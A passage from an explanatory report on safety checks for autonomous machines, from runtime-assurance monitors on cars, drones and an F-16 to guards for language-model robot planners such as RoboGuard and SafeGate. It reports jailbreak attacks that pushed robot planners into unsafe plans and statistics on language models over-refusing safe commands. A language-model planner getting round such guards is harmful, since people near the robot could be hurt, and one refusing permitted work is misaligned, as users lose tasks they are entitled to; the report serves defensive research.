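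Clinics and mission teams can measure the catch rate by adding plans with known errors to the reviewers' queue, under controls that keep those plans from ever reaching a patient or a rover. Reviewers then also see errors more often. Programs can do the arithmetic, since they do not tire, which gives people more time for questions such as whether the outline is right. Staff may still be short of time, though. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left Perseverance's robotic operations team in little more than a year, and that because of budget cuts the team could replace only 40 per cent of them.

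A reviewer helps most when they have evidence that the planner did not have. A second look at the same orbital images might not have made the sand ripples any easier to see.

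## Checking during motion and falling back safely: aircraft, cars and factory arms

When Deep Space 1's ion engine kept running past its planned shutdown, nobody was in danger and the engineers had a day to find out why. When a car misses a planned braking point, there is no time to investigate. A car can also follow its plan perfectly and still get into trouble, because another driver may change lanes half a second after the plan is checked. In both cases, the machine needs a check that runs while it moves and a safe action to take if that check fails.

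### An unverified planner with a verified backup

In the usual design, an unverified planner controls the machine most of the time, a runtime monitor predicts whether the machine is about to break a limit, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if so. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for critical engineering work, traces the idea to the "Simplex architecture" that Sha published in 2001.

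Aviation engineers call the method *runtime assurance*. The standards body ASTM sets out how to build it for drones in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The planner or other unverified part is the "complex function", and four verified components surround it:

- The *input manager* checks incoming data, for example by comparing independent measurements with each other.
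- The *safety monitor* watches the complex function, the aircraft or both.
- The *recovery function* produces commands meant to keep the aircraft safe.
- The *switch* passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor selects.

The complex function can be a neural network or a commercial product whose source code the aircraft's manufacturer has never seen. The manufacturer can also upgrade it after certification with less new approval work, which suits AI planners because they change often. Under this design, condition 3, that the machine does what the checked plan says, depends mostly on a much smaller set of programs instead of on the planner.

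This only helps if the monitor is simpler than the planner. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that flying a whole route is far more complex than predicting whether an aircraft will be safe over the next short stretch. That is plausible for a minimum altitude rule, since the monitor needs little more than height, speed and some physics. It is much less plausible for the school-bus rule, because the monitor has to recognise flashing lights just as the planner does. If both use the same camera software, an error in it gives both the same false fact. *GURU* cites a similar problem in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault shared by every identical copy of a program. The established defence there is to use programs with different designs.

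### How early the switch must come

ASTM calls the limit a "predefined bound" and counts any violation of it as a failure of the runtime-assurance system. The recovery function takes over before that, at the "trigger threshold". The gap between the two has to be wide enough for the monitor and switch to respond and for the whole recovery manoeuvre to finish.

Suppose a drone must stay inside a *geofence*, a boundary stored in its software. Its recovery function brakes at 4 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the danger arises.

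| Speed towards the fence | Distance covered in 0.4 s | Braking distance | Latest safe trigger point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4 m | 12.5 m | 16.5 m from the fence |
| 20 m/s | 8 m | 50 m | 58 m |
| 30 m/s | 12 m | 112.5 m | 124.5 m |

Suppose the engineers set the trigger at 40 metres from the fence. At 10 m/s the drone stops with more than 20 metres to spare. At 20 m/s it has 32 metres left when it begins to brake and crosses the fence at 12 m/s, even though the monitor detected the danger and the recovery function worked as designed. ASTM allows thresholds that change with the situation, so the trigger distance here could change with speed. If a tailwind cut the braking to 3 m/s², the trigger point at 20 m/s would move from 58 to about 75 metres.

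The system protects the drone only in conditions that both the monitor and the recovery function cover. ASTM calls this overlap the "RTA system coverage". For example, detecting icing doesn't protect the drone if the recovery function can't fly an iced-up aircraft.

### A car that always has a way to stop

Unlike a fence, other cars move, so a monitor for road traffic needs a *reachable set*, which contains every state a system could get into by a given time. For another vehicle, the useful set is every part of the road it could occupy by then.

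Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², and will not exceed 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). After one second, its front bumper could be anywhere on a stretch of road 5 metres long. The stretch grows to 16 metres after two seconds and 30 metres after three. If an automated car's plan avoids each stretch at the matching time, the two cars cannot collide as long as the other driver stays within the assumed limits.

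The sets grow so fast that a plan several seconds long will often run into one. A monitor that rejected every such plan would leave the car standing in dense traffic. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, avoid this by not requiring the whole plan to be safe. Their checker does the following in each planning cycle:

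1. It takes the planner's intended trajectory, which is comfortable and avoids the *most likely* movements of other road users.
2. It computes the reachable sets, which cover all *legal* movements.
3. It finds the *time-to-react*, the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car could still escape every reachable set.
4. From that moment it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state the car can safely remain in, such as standing still in a suitable place.
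5. If this succeeds, the car may drive the first part of the intended trajectory, with the fail-safe trajectory attached to its end.

The proof that this keeps the car safe works by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. While it drives one verified trajectory, the checker tries to verify the next. If that works, the car switches to the new trajectory. Otherwise it stays on the old one, which already ends in a safe stop, so failing to find a new plan in time is not dangerous in itself.

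By the same reasoning, the backup need not be verified if the monitor that checks it is. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that even a neural network can propose the emergency manoeuvres, provided that the monitor checks each proposal and the machine falls back on the last one that passed.

A car can sometimes avoid a collision by changing lanes instead of braking. With Pek and Althoff's test values, a car doing 13.9 m/s towards a stationary obstacle needs about 28 metres to stop at 4 m/s², including a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Moving 3.5 metres sideways at up to 8 m/s² takes about 1.2 seconds, and the car covers 17 metres in that time. If the next lane is free, the car can therefore travel about 11 metres further before it has to act.

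### The tests in Munich

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they put a foam dummy of a car in the BMW's lane and used a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. The planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s without reacting to the dummy. At seven seconds, the car switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped directly in front of the dummy.

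In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the car changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian and then stopped. The checks in these three experiments took between 13 and 26 milliseconds, and the car stayed safe in all 127 experiments.

The scenes were simple, and the foam pedestrian stood still while software supplied its movements, so the experiments tested the manoeuvres better than they tested perception. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) used critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. There too, the automated car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that had no information about other road users. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the approach to a language-model planner. It checks the model's decisions with reachable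 sets and traffic rules, and computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel.

The method guarantees "legal safety", which means the car does not *cause* an accident as long as everyone else drives legally. Pek and Althoff's prediction can adjust to a driver who is already breaking the rules, but it does not cover every violation in advance. This gap matters because illegal driving was common in the German motorway recordings. If somebody cuts in and brakes too hard, the guarantee may help the manufacturer show in court who was at fault, but it does not protect the passengers from a crash.

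The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and that the car follows the fail-safe trajectory accurately. Pek and Althoff suggest allowing for steering and braking errors by treating obstacles as larger than they are. They leave the size of that allowance to other work, so part of condition 3 is unresolved.

### Flight tests on an F-16

Military jets have for years had an automatic ground collision avoidance system, a well-known form of runtime assurance that compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, partly because pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness in hard turns.

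Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version called Guardrails. Its monitor repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, began now. It computes a margin from two numbers, the closest the aircraft would come to any limit during the manoeuvre, and how far inside a permanently safe region it would be at the end. The smaller number is the margin:

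margin = min( lowest clearance during the backup, final clearance inside the safe region )

Suppose a jet is 200 metres above its minimum altitude and the backup manoeuvre can accelerate it upwards at 20 m/s². If the jet is descending at 50 m/s, it loses another 62.5 metres before levelling out, so its lowest clearance is 137.5 metres. At 100 m/s it would lose 250 metres, for a lowest clearance of −50 metres. The backup manoeuvre could then no longer keep the jet above the minimum, even though it is still 200 metres above it when the manoeuvre starts.

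Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with the backup's, whereas older systems switch completely from one to the other. Far from any limit, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the backup's share grows, and at the limit it has full control.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew 14 test scenarios in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, using a modified F-16. The scenarios tested limits on altitude, acceleration and location (a geofence), alone and in combination. The pilot sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits, but the aircraft stayed within all of them in every test.

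That is strong evidence that the system works for these limits on this aircraft, since a skilled pilot looking for a violation is a harder test than ordinary flying. Singletary and colleagues present the system as suitable for AI pilots too, but a human flew all 14 scenarios. An AI could produce stranger commands than a pilot would think of, though the design makes no assumptions about where the commands come from. The more important limitation is that the system needed only altitude, acceleration and the aircraft's own position, which are all available on board. To avoid another aircraft, it would also need to know where that aircraft is.

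### Who gives way to a drone?

*Detect-and-avoid* equipment finds other aircraft and steers clear of them. It replaces a pilot's eyes, and the rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight depend on what it can detect.

The United States had no general rule for such flights at the start of December 2026, so operators needed individual permission. Only about 240 had it when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule called Part 108 in August 2025, according to a company quoted in FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to publish the final version, which had been under White House review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a Department of Transportation official said in July that the final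 rule would be very close to the public proposal.

The FAA's proposed rule would require drones to have technology that automatically detects and avoids other aircraft, according to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*. Restrictions would increase with the number of people below, and flights over the two most densely populated categories of area would require an operating certificate instead of a simpler permit.

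The right-of-way provisions drew the most comment. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises them:

| Crewed aircraft | Who gives way |
|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position by radio | Drone |
| Does not broadcast, but is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone |
| Does not broadcast, and is in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Class B or C) or over the most densely populated areas | Drone |
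| Does not broadcast, anywhere else | Crewed aircraft |

A formula for this rule depends on whether the other aircraft is broadcasting its position, which only that aircraft can supply. If a pilot's transmitter has failed without warning, the pilot expects the drone to give way, but the drone has the right of way. In January 2026, the FAA asked whether position-broadcasting devices should have to alert the pilot when they stop working.

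The proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA's summary includes no such requirement around a small rural airfield, but a drone there would still have to give way to a landing aircraft. Its operator might have to keep it away from the airfield altogether to be sure of complying.

Distance explains much of the dispute over detection. A drone at 30 m/s and a light aircraft at 60 m/s approach each other head-on at 90 m/s. If the drone needs 20 seconds to detect the aircraft, choose a manoeuvre and get out of the way, it has to detect the aircraft from 1.8 kilometres away. A radio broadcast can make that easy, but it may be difficult with a camera small enough for a delivery drone. Some commenters told the FAA that detect-and-avoid equipment would be too expensive and that its value was unproven.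 A smaller group opposed making crewed aircraft carry transmitters and thought more of the cost should fall on drones.

The proposed Part 108 also leaves little room for a human fallback. Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems, and industry groups objected that this effectively rules out direct piloting (DLA Piper, 2025). ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the recovery function, but under the proposal software would have to handle nearly all of the recovery.

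### The distance between a robot and a person

Factory arms have the most explicit formula of the three settings. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, describes *speed and separation monitoring*, in which sensors track people near a robot and the robot has to stop before anyone can reach it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, took over this material. The minimum distance is

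S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

The terms are:

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches. If the system does not measure it, engineers use 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the reaction time of the sensors and controller, and T_s is the time the robot takes to stop after that.
- B is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensors respond.
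- Z combines the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot, which the standard lists separately.

The formula resembles the one for following distance on the road, except that it assumes the person keeps walking towards the robot until the robot has stopped. For example, suppose a robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds with even braking, where C is 20 centimetres and Z is 10 centimetres.

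| Robot speed | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | C + Z | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.30 m | 0.61 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.30 m | 0.79 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 1.19 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.30 m | 2.22 m |

About half of the distance comes from the person's walking, so a longer reaction time adds a lot to it. If a slower vision system raised T_r from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, the minimum at 1 m/s would grow by 52 centimetres, to 1.71 metres. An engineer who wants to use a large AI model to recognise people needs extra floor space to allow for its computing time.

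The table also shows how to avoid unnecessary stops. When somebody comes within 1.19 metres, the robot can slow to 0.5 m/s and keep working until the distance falls to 0.79 metres. It must start slowing early enough to reach the lower speed in time, as with the drone and the fence.

A person may move faster than the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the arm takes to stop from 1 m/s, and could run into it while it is still moving. Stopping time also depends on the load and how far the arm is extended, so a time measured with an empty gripper is too short for a heavy workpiece.

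### Where each machine can come to rest

A factory arm has the easiest fallback because its brakes can hold it still for as long as necessary. But a stop can leave a worker's hand trapped between the arm and a fixture, so someone must be able to move the arm without restarting its program.

Other machines can stay in their fallback state for only a limited time, or only in certain places.

| Machine | First response | How long it stays safe | Main remaining danger |
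|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Stop | Indefinitely | Trapping someone, or dropping a load |
| Car | Brake, or swerve and then brake | Depends on where it stops | A collision from behind; blocking others |
| Multi-rotor drone | Hover, return or land | Until the battery runs low | Landing on people or traffic |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Level off or climb | Until the fuel runs low | It still has to land |
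| Ship | Slow down or hold position | Depends on wind, current and engines | Drifting ashore or into traffic |
| Surgical robot | Hold still or withdraw | Depends on the tissue and the step | Tearing or bleeding |

A car that follows its monitor and stops in a live lane becomes an obstacle. Drivers behind should be able to stop, but many follow too closely. The car may also block an ambulance, as a Waymo did in Austin. Pek and Althoff's definition requires a state in which the car can safely remain indefinitely, and whether a stretch of road qualifies depends on the map and the law. On a level crossing, for example, it is safer to keep driving than to stop.

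A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Returning to level flight, as Guardrails does, gives the pilot or planner time to find a proper solution. If the planner has failed, another verified program or a person still has to land the aircraft.

A ship can hold position as a fallback only while its engines work. If they fail, it starts to drift. At one knot, about half a metre per second, a ship drifting towards rocks two kilometres away would reach them in a little over an hour, and at two knots in half that time. A crew can use the time to restart an engine or drop an anchor, but an uncrewed ship needs a backup engine or a tug within reach.

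For a surgical robot, the best response to a fault depends on what the instrument is doing. If it is clamping a blood vessel, it should probably keep holding, because letting go could cause bleeding. If it is a needle in tissue that moves as the patient breathes, holding rigidly still could cause a tear. A single rule such as "stop on any fault" cannot be right for both, and for now the surgeon judges which response is best. To make that judgement, the recovery function would need to know the stage of the operation, which would make it more complex and harder to verify.

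### Do monitors stop machines too often?

A monitor designed for the worst case will sometimes interrupt safe behaviour. If a car's monitor does this often enough, passengers complain, other drivers run into the back of the car, and engineers come under pressure to loosen the monitor's limits.

Pek and Althoff measured how often this would happen. In March 2019, a person drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route between two BMW sites in and near Munich, in afternoon traffic. The researchers then ran their checker on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the planner's intentions. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64 per cent. They examined each failure by hand.

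| Judgement | Reason | Failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Justified | Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Justified | Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| Unjustified | Prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 |
| Unjustified | Numerical failure in the software | 14 |
| Unjustified | A car left the mapped area | 7 |

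The 54 unjustified failures make up 0.87 per cent of all checks. If this drive lasted the average 23 minutes, the checker ran about four or five times a second. The longest unjustified intervention took 1.75 seconds, or roughly eight checks, so the 54 failures must belong to at least about seven separate interventions, or about one every three minutes. Pek and Althoff reply that even the longest would have slowed the car by only 30 per cent and that passengers would not have noticed it immediately, though drivers behind might have.

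It is also debatable whether the 18 cases of uncertainty were justified. Caution was right given the information the checker had, but better sensors might have shown that nothing was wrong.

Engineers can prevent 21 of the 54 interventions, those caused by numerical failures or by the car leaving the map, without making the monitor less strict. Adding right-of-way rules would prevent most of the others, but the monitor would then assume that oncoming drivers wait when they should. The car would have less protection from a driver who didn't, though almost all vehicles in the German intersection recordings did.

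Keeping emergency braking comfortable also causes interventions. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentler braking takes longer, so the monitor has to predict further ahead, where the reachable sets are larger and more plans fail. From 13.9 m/s, a car needs about 7 seconds to stop at 2 m/s² but 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s². The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, which is less comfortable for passengers on the rare occasions when the car has to make an emergency stop.

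*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a monitor that lets the main controller leave the region where the backup is known to work, if it first shows that its own path is safe. This reduces interventions but gives the main controller more to compute while the machine is moving.

A monitor can even improve performance if the planner is poor. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) added one to a driving system based on a model that handles images and text. The monitor simulated each action a few steps ahead and, when a vehicle or pedestrian was close, replaced any action that would break a formula learned from recorded driving. On a simulated benchmark, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and total infractions from 20 to 7, while the driving score rose from 63.0 to 65.6. The score includes penalties for infractions, so the rise shows that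 the interventions helped the score more than they hurt it, but not that the car got further along its routes. The same monitor might have lowered a better driving system's score, because there would have been fewer collisions to prevent.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* proposes learning when to switch by trial and error, balancing safety against efficiency. This may well reduce needless interventions, but it also puts a learned component into the safety monitor, and ASTM's standard requires the monitor to be verified.

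The easiest way to reduce interventions is to assume that the car can brake harder. If the monitor assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² instead of 4, the braking distance from 13.9 m/s falls from 24 to 12 metres, and many more plans pass. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the car would stop 12 metres beyond the point the monitor calculated.

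## Hazards the written rules do not name: language-model planners in robots

The separation formula for factory arms can stop a robot before it reaches a person, but it doesn't account for what the robot is holding. A kitchen robot that puts a metal bowl in a microwave can keep its distance from everyone and still start a fire. Traffic law covers most of the dangers drivers meet because lawmakers have been adding to it for more than a century, but kitchens and workshops have no comparable code. A robot that accepts any request in plain words will eventually meet a hazard that its rules leave out, and a plan that follows every rule can then be dangerous.

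### From a request to a list of actions

Engineers usually give a language-model planner a fixed set of *skills*, short programs for actions such as picking up an object. The model receives the list of skills, a text description of the scene and the user's request. It outputs a sequence of skills, or a program that calls them, and other software turns each skill into movements.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, use nine such skills for a simulated household robot. If somebody asks this robot to heat the soup on the counter, a sensible plan is:

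1. walk(bowl)
2. grab(bowl)
3. walk(microwave)
4. open(microwave)
5. putin(bowl, microwave)
6. close(microwave)
7. switchon(microwave)

Like the Mars rover's actions, each skill has preconditions, and this plan meets all of them. The robot's hand is empty before it grabs the bowl, and the robot is standing at the microwave with the bowl in its hand before step 5. But these preconditions cover only what is physically possible, so the plan meets them whether the bowl is steel or china.

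To decide whether the robot should go ahead, somebody or something has to answer three separate questions:

| Question | Usual safeguard | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request acceptable? | A filter that reads the request | "Store the bleach in the juice bottle" |
| Does the plan keep the stated rules? | A plan checker | The robot makes tea and leaves the hob on, against a rule |
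| Is each motion safe? | A monitor during motion | The robot hands over a cup but swings its arm past someone's face |

The soup request is harmless, and the robot can carry it out with slow, careful movements. Only a plan checker with a rule about metal could catch the steel bowl.

Kim and colleagues similarly sort research on robot manipulation by whether a safeguard acts on the plan, the choice of each movement or the movement itself. They warn that a safeguard at one of these points does not make the whole robot safe, and they find little evidence so far for safeguards on the choice of movements.

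### Enforcing rules that somebody has written

The simplest way to make a language-model planner follow rules is to put them in its prompt, but then nothing stops the robot if the model overlooks one. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) adds a checker between the model and the robot. The model proposes one action at a time, and the checker tracks the robot's state and compares each action with rules written in temporal logic. If an action would break a rule, the checker blocks it and sends the model the reason, and the model proposes another.

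The experiments compared three agents built on GPT-4: one without the rules, one with the rules in its prompt, and one with the checker. This is a good design because it separates the benefit of knowing the rules from the benefit of enforcing them. But checking one action at a time can still leave a robot stuck. It may lift a hot pan, which no rule forbids, and then have no surface within reach where the rules allow it to put the pan down.

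Checking a whole program in advance can reveal such problems. Yang, Ward and colleagues, whose pedestrian rule inspired the corridor example, also had a robot fetch a backpack from a lounge. The robot was allowed to ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. In one program, the robot asked each person in turn. The model checker found a case that few trial runs would include, in which the first person takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person about a backpack that is no longer there.

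The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on 100 driving programs that had passed the checker. The share of new driving programs that followed the rules rose to nearly 100 per cent. On two other robots with different rules, the share rose by an average of 30 per cent. On the driving tasks, including a single worked example in the prompt worked about as well as the training. None of the driving rules required the robot to reach its destination, so these figures do not reflect any increase in failed tasks.

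*VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the checker's findings to improve the skills instead of the model. Each skill contains a rule, a template for plans, and a labelling function that translates the robot's states and commands into the terms of the rules. The system writes a plan from the template, and NuSMV checks it. If the plan fails, a language model receives the broken rule in words and rewrites the skill, so the correction also benefits later plans.

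In tests with a ground robot and a drone, the researchers checked 400 plans against 11 rules, such as staying below 10 metres. Plans from the improved skills satisfied about 97 per cent of the rules, while compliance levelled off near 85 per cent with a method that rewrote an ordinary prompt. On new requests for four of the skills, the robots completed 80 to 96 per cent of the tasks, depending on the skill.

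The 97 per cent is a share of rules, so if each plan has to satisfy five rules and the failures are independent, only about 86 per cent of plans (0.97⁵) satisfy all five. The guarantee also depends on the labelling function, which a language model writes and nobody verifies. If that function labels a slowly rolling robot as stopped, the checker approves a plan in which the robot keeps rolling towards a person.

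All these methods check an action or plan that the model has finished. Many newer models first write out a long chain of reasoning, and Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, check plans during that stage. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the software pauses it and has a copy of the model write down the plan so far. VAL, the plan validator, then checks this draft:

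- If the draft is valid and reaches the goal, the software stops the model and uses the draft.
- If it is safe but incomplete, the model continues undisturbed.
- If it breaks a rule, the software adds the reason to the model's text.
- If the same fault appears three times in a row, the software tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

Stopping early matters because the models sometimes found a correct plan and then replaced it with an incorrect one. In a set of 100 problems about lifts and passengers, the largest model failed 32 times, and in 27 of those cases an earlier draft had been valid. The models also often left errors uncorrected, revising on average fewer than 37 per cent of their unsafe drafts at the next step.

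The main test used 500 planning puzzles, and a second used simulated household tasks. The table shows the share of tasks for which models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters produced a valid plan.

| Method | Puzzles, 14B | Puzzles, 32B | Household, 14B | Household, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checks | 54.8% | 82.8% | 20% | 34% |
| Checks during reasoning | 78.2% | 93.2% | 59% | 52% |
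| Checks on finished plans, up to three rounds | 83.2% | 92.6% | – | – |
| Both kinds of check | 90.8% | 98.4% | 69% | 61% |

Checking during reasoning worked much better than no checks, but on the puzzles it did no better overall than checking finished plans and asking the model again. Using both worked best. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every puzzle, so a language model is useful mainly where nobody has written the formal description that such a program needs.

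In the puzzles, "unsafe" also has a narrow meaning, mostly that an action's preconditions do not hold, as when a plan moves a block that has another on top of it. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover anything missing from the task's description, and the same is true of the other methods in this group. Any of them could keep the steel bowl out of the microwave if somebody supplied the formula G ¬(metal_inside ∧ microwave_on), but none would produce that formula itself.

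### General rules and a particular room

A designer cannot write formulas for every object in every home, but can write general rules such as "do not harm anyone". Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a system called RoboGuard that turns such rules into formulas for the scene the robot is in:

1. Before use, the designer supplies the general rules and a description of the robot's skills.
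2. During use, the robot keeps a map of the places and objects it has found.
3. A second language model, separate from the planner, reads the rules and the map. It reasons about each rule in turn and writes formulas such as G ¬goto(person_1).
4. An ordinary program checks the planner's proposal against these formulas.
5. If the proposal passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the program replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

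The second model never sees the user's request, so a manipulative request cannot influence it directly. The last step simplifies the method by Tůmová and colleagues for handling conflicting rules. In this version, the robot follows either the whole proposal or only the safety formulas, so it cannot drop one bad step and keep the rest.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with 70 prompts intended to make a robot do harm, in a simulated laboratory, office floor and office park. When they used an automated method to get around the planner's own refusals, 92.3 per cent of attempts produced an unsafe plan without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2 per cent when the attacking program had access to RoboGuard's internal workings. On a real robot, RoboGuard blocked all the harmful plans.

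All ten harmless tasks still succeeded, but the sample is small. A guard that wrongly blocked an average of one harmless task in ten would have a 35 per cent chance of allowing all ten.

The method's protection against attacks depends almost entirely on the formulas in step 3. When the second model did not write out its reasoning, the share of attacks that succeeded on the office floor rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. Even with the reasoning, the formulas can be wrong. In one published example, the model's written reasoning is that a robot must leave a doorway immediately to avoid blocking it. But the model then writes G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)). F means "eventually", so the formula allows the robot to stand in the doorway for an hour.

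The robot's map can also be wrong. If the robot has not yet detected a person, RoboGuard has no formula to protect that person, and Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as one of RoboGuard's main limitations. They also note that newer models that turn images and instructions directly into movements will need separate guards, because these models produce no plan to check.

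### A gate based on machine-safety standards

Unlike RoboGuard, which starts from rules, engineers who design machines start from hazards. The international standard ISO 12100 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and describes three stages leading to harm. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a hot surface. A *hazardous situation* arises when a person is exposed to a hazard, and *harm* is the injury or damage that can follow. ISO 13482, published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including robots that assist people at home.

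*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* borrows this approach for a system called SafeGate, which looks for hazards before the planner writes a plan. A language model examines the request at three levels: the task alone, the task in this room, and the task for this user. At each level it considers four kinds of hazard, which gives 12 combinations:

- physical hazards, such as burns and cuts
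- psychological hazards, such as fear or loss of privacy
- operational hazards, such as a load the robot cannot lift
- consequential hazards, where the action goes well but leaves something dangerous behind, such as a box on the stairs

For the soup, the first level would include the risk of scalding. The second should include the steel bowl, if the room description lists the bowl's material. The third might include whether the user is a small child.

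SafeGate then matches each hazard to a library of templates, each with conditions that prevent one type of hazard. An ordinary program with fixed rules decides whether the task can go ahead. It rejects the request if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. If important information is missing, it asks the user for it. If a hazard has no template, it holds the task until somebody adds one. Otherwise it approves the request and combines the templates into a *task safety contract*. The plan checker uses this contract before the robot moves, and a runtime monitor uses it once the robot starts moving. If the monitor finds a violation, the robot stops and the planner cannot restart it.

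The researchers compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, with two language models that judged the requests directly, and with SELP, a planner that translates the user's command into a temporal logic formula and blocks any action that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. They used 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous. For example, a command to bring a bottle to somebody in the bedroom is ambiguous if nobody has said what is in the bottle.

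| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate has the best combination of results in the first two columns. It blocked all 100 unsafe commands, which is good evidence that it would miss fewer than about 3 per cent of similar ones. It wrongly blocked about 7 per cent of the safe commands, while GPT-4o alone blocked nearly half.

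The last column covers ambiguous commands, for which the researchers treat asking as the right response. SafeGate asked about only 13 of 46 and decided the other 33 by itself, while GPT-4o asked about 42. A household could reasonably prefer a robot that asks too often to one that guesses what is in a bottle.

The result is also weak evidence of compliance with ISO 13482. The researchers took their categories from the standard's general framework rather than loading the whole standard, and they wrote the first templates themselves. A manufacturer using SafeGate would still have to show that its robot met the standard's requirements.

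### One guard, five test results

Three research groups have now tested RoboGuard, with very different results.

| Test | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless or mixed requests |
|---|---|---|
| 70 attack prompts, Ravichandran and colleagues | 2.3% | 10 of 10 harmless tasks completed |
| 70 attack prompts, Taheri and colleagues | 5.7% | None in the test |
| 97 long requests, mostly mixed, Taheri and colleagues | 9.3% | 16.5% of all requests handled correctly |
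| 230 household and workplace commands, SafeGate's designers | 39% | 74.7% of safe commands accepted |
| 30 simulated hazards, SafeGate's designers | 93% | None in the test |

RoboGuard did well against requests for harm that its general rules already covered. It did badly when the danger came from missing information, a combination of harmless things, or the state the robot left the room in. Nobody was trying to trick it in those cases, so a filter for malicious requests gives little protection when a well-meant request, such as one for hot soup, leads to danger.

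The table also shows how much a score depends on who writes the test. SafeGate and RuleGraph, the system from Taheri and colleagues, each come first in their own designers' experiments. A test with only harmful requests also gives full marks to a robot that refuses everything.

RuleGraph is meant for requests that mix harmless and harmful parts, such as putting an oven mitt on the counter and leaving the oven on with its door open. It discards the harmful part, writes a plan for the rest under each relevant rule, and merges these plans step by step. A separate language model judges every version without seeing the planner's explanation, so a persuasive explanation cannot improve its assessment of a bad plan.

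RuleGraph let no harmful request through in either set and handled 83.5 per cent of the long ones correctly. It also completed all 40 harmless requests in a separate test. When the researchers replaced the separate plans with a single one that had to satisfy every rule at once, about 2 per cent of the harmful requests got through and the share handled correctly fell to 67 per cent.

### Can a model supply the missing rules?

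Language models are trained on a lot of text about kitchens, including what happens to metal in a microwave, so they might be able to fill gaps in a rule set. To do this, a model has to identify the hazard, state the right rule and then follow it throughout a long plan.

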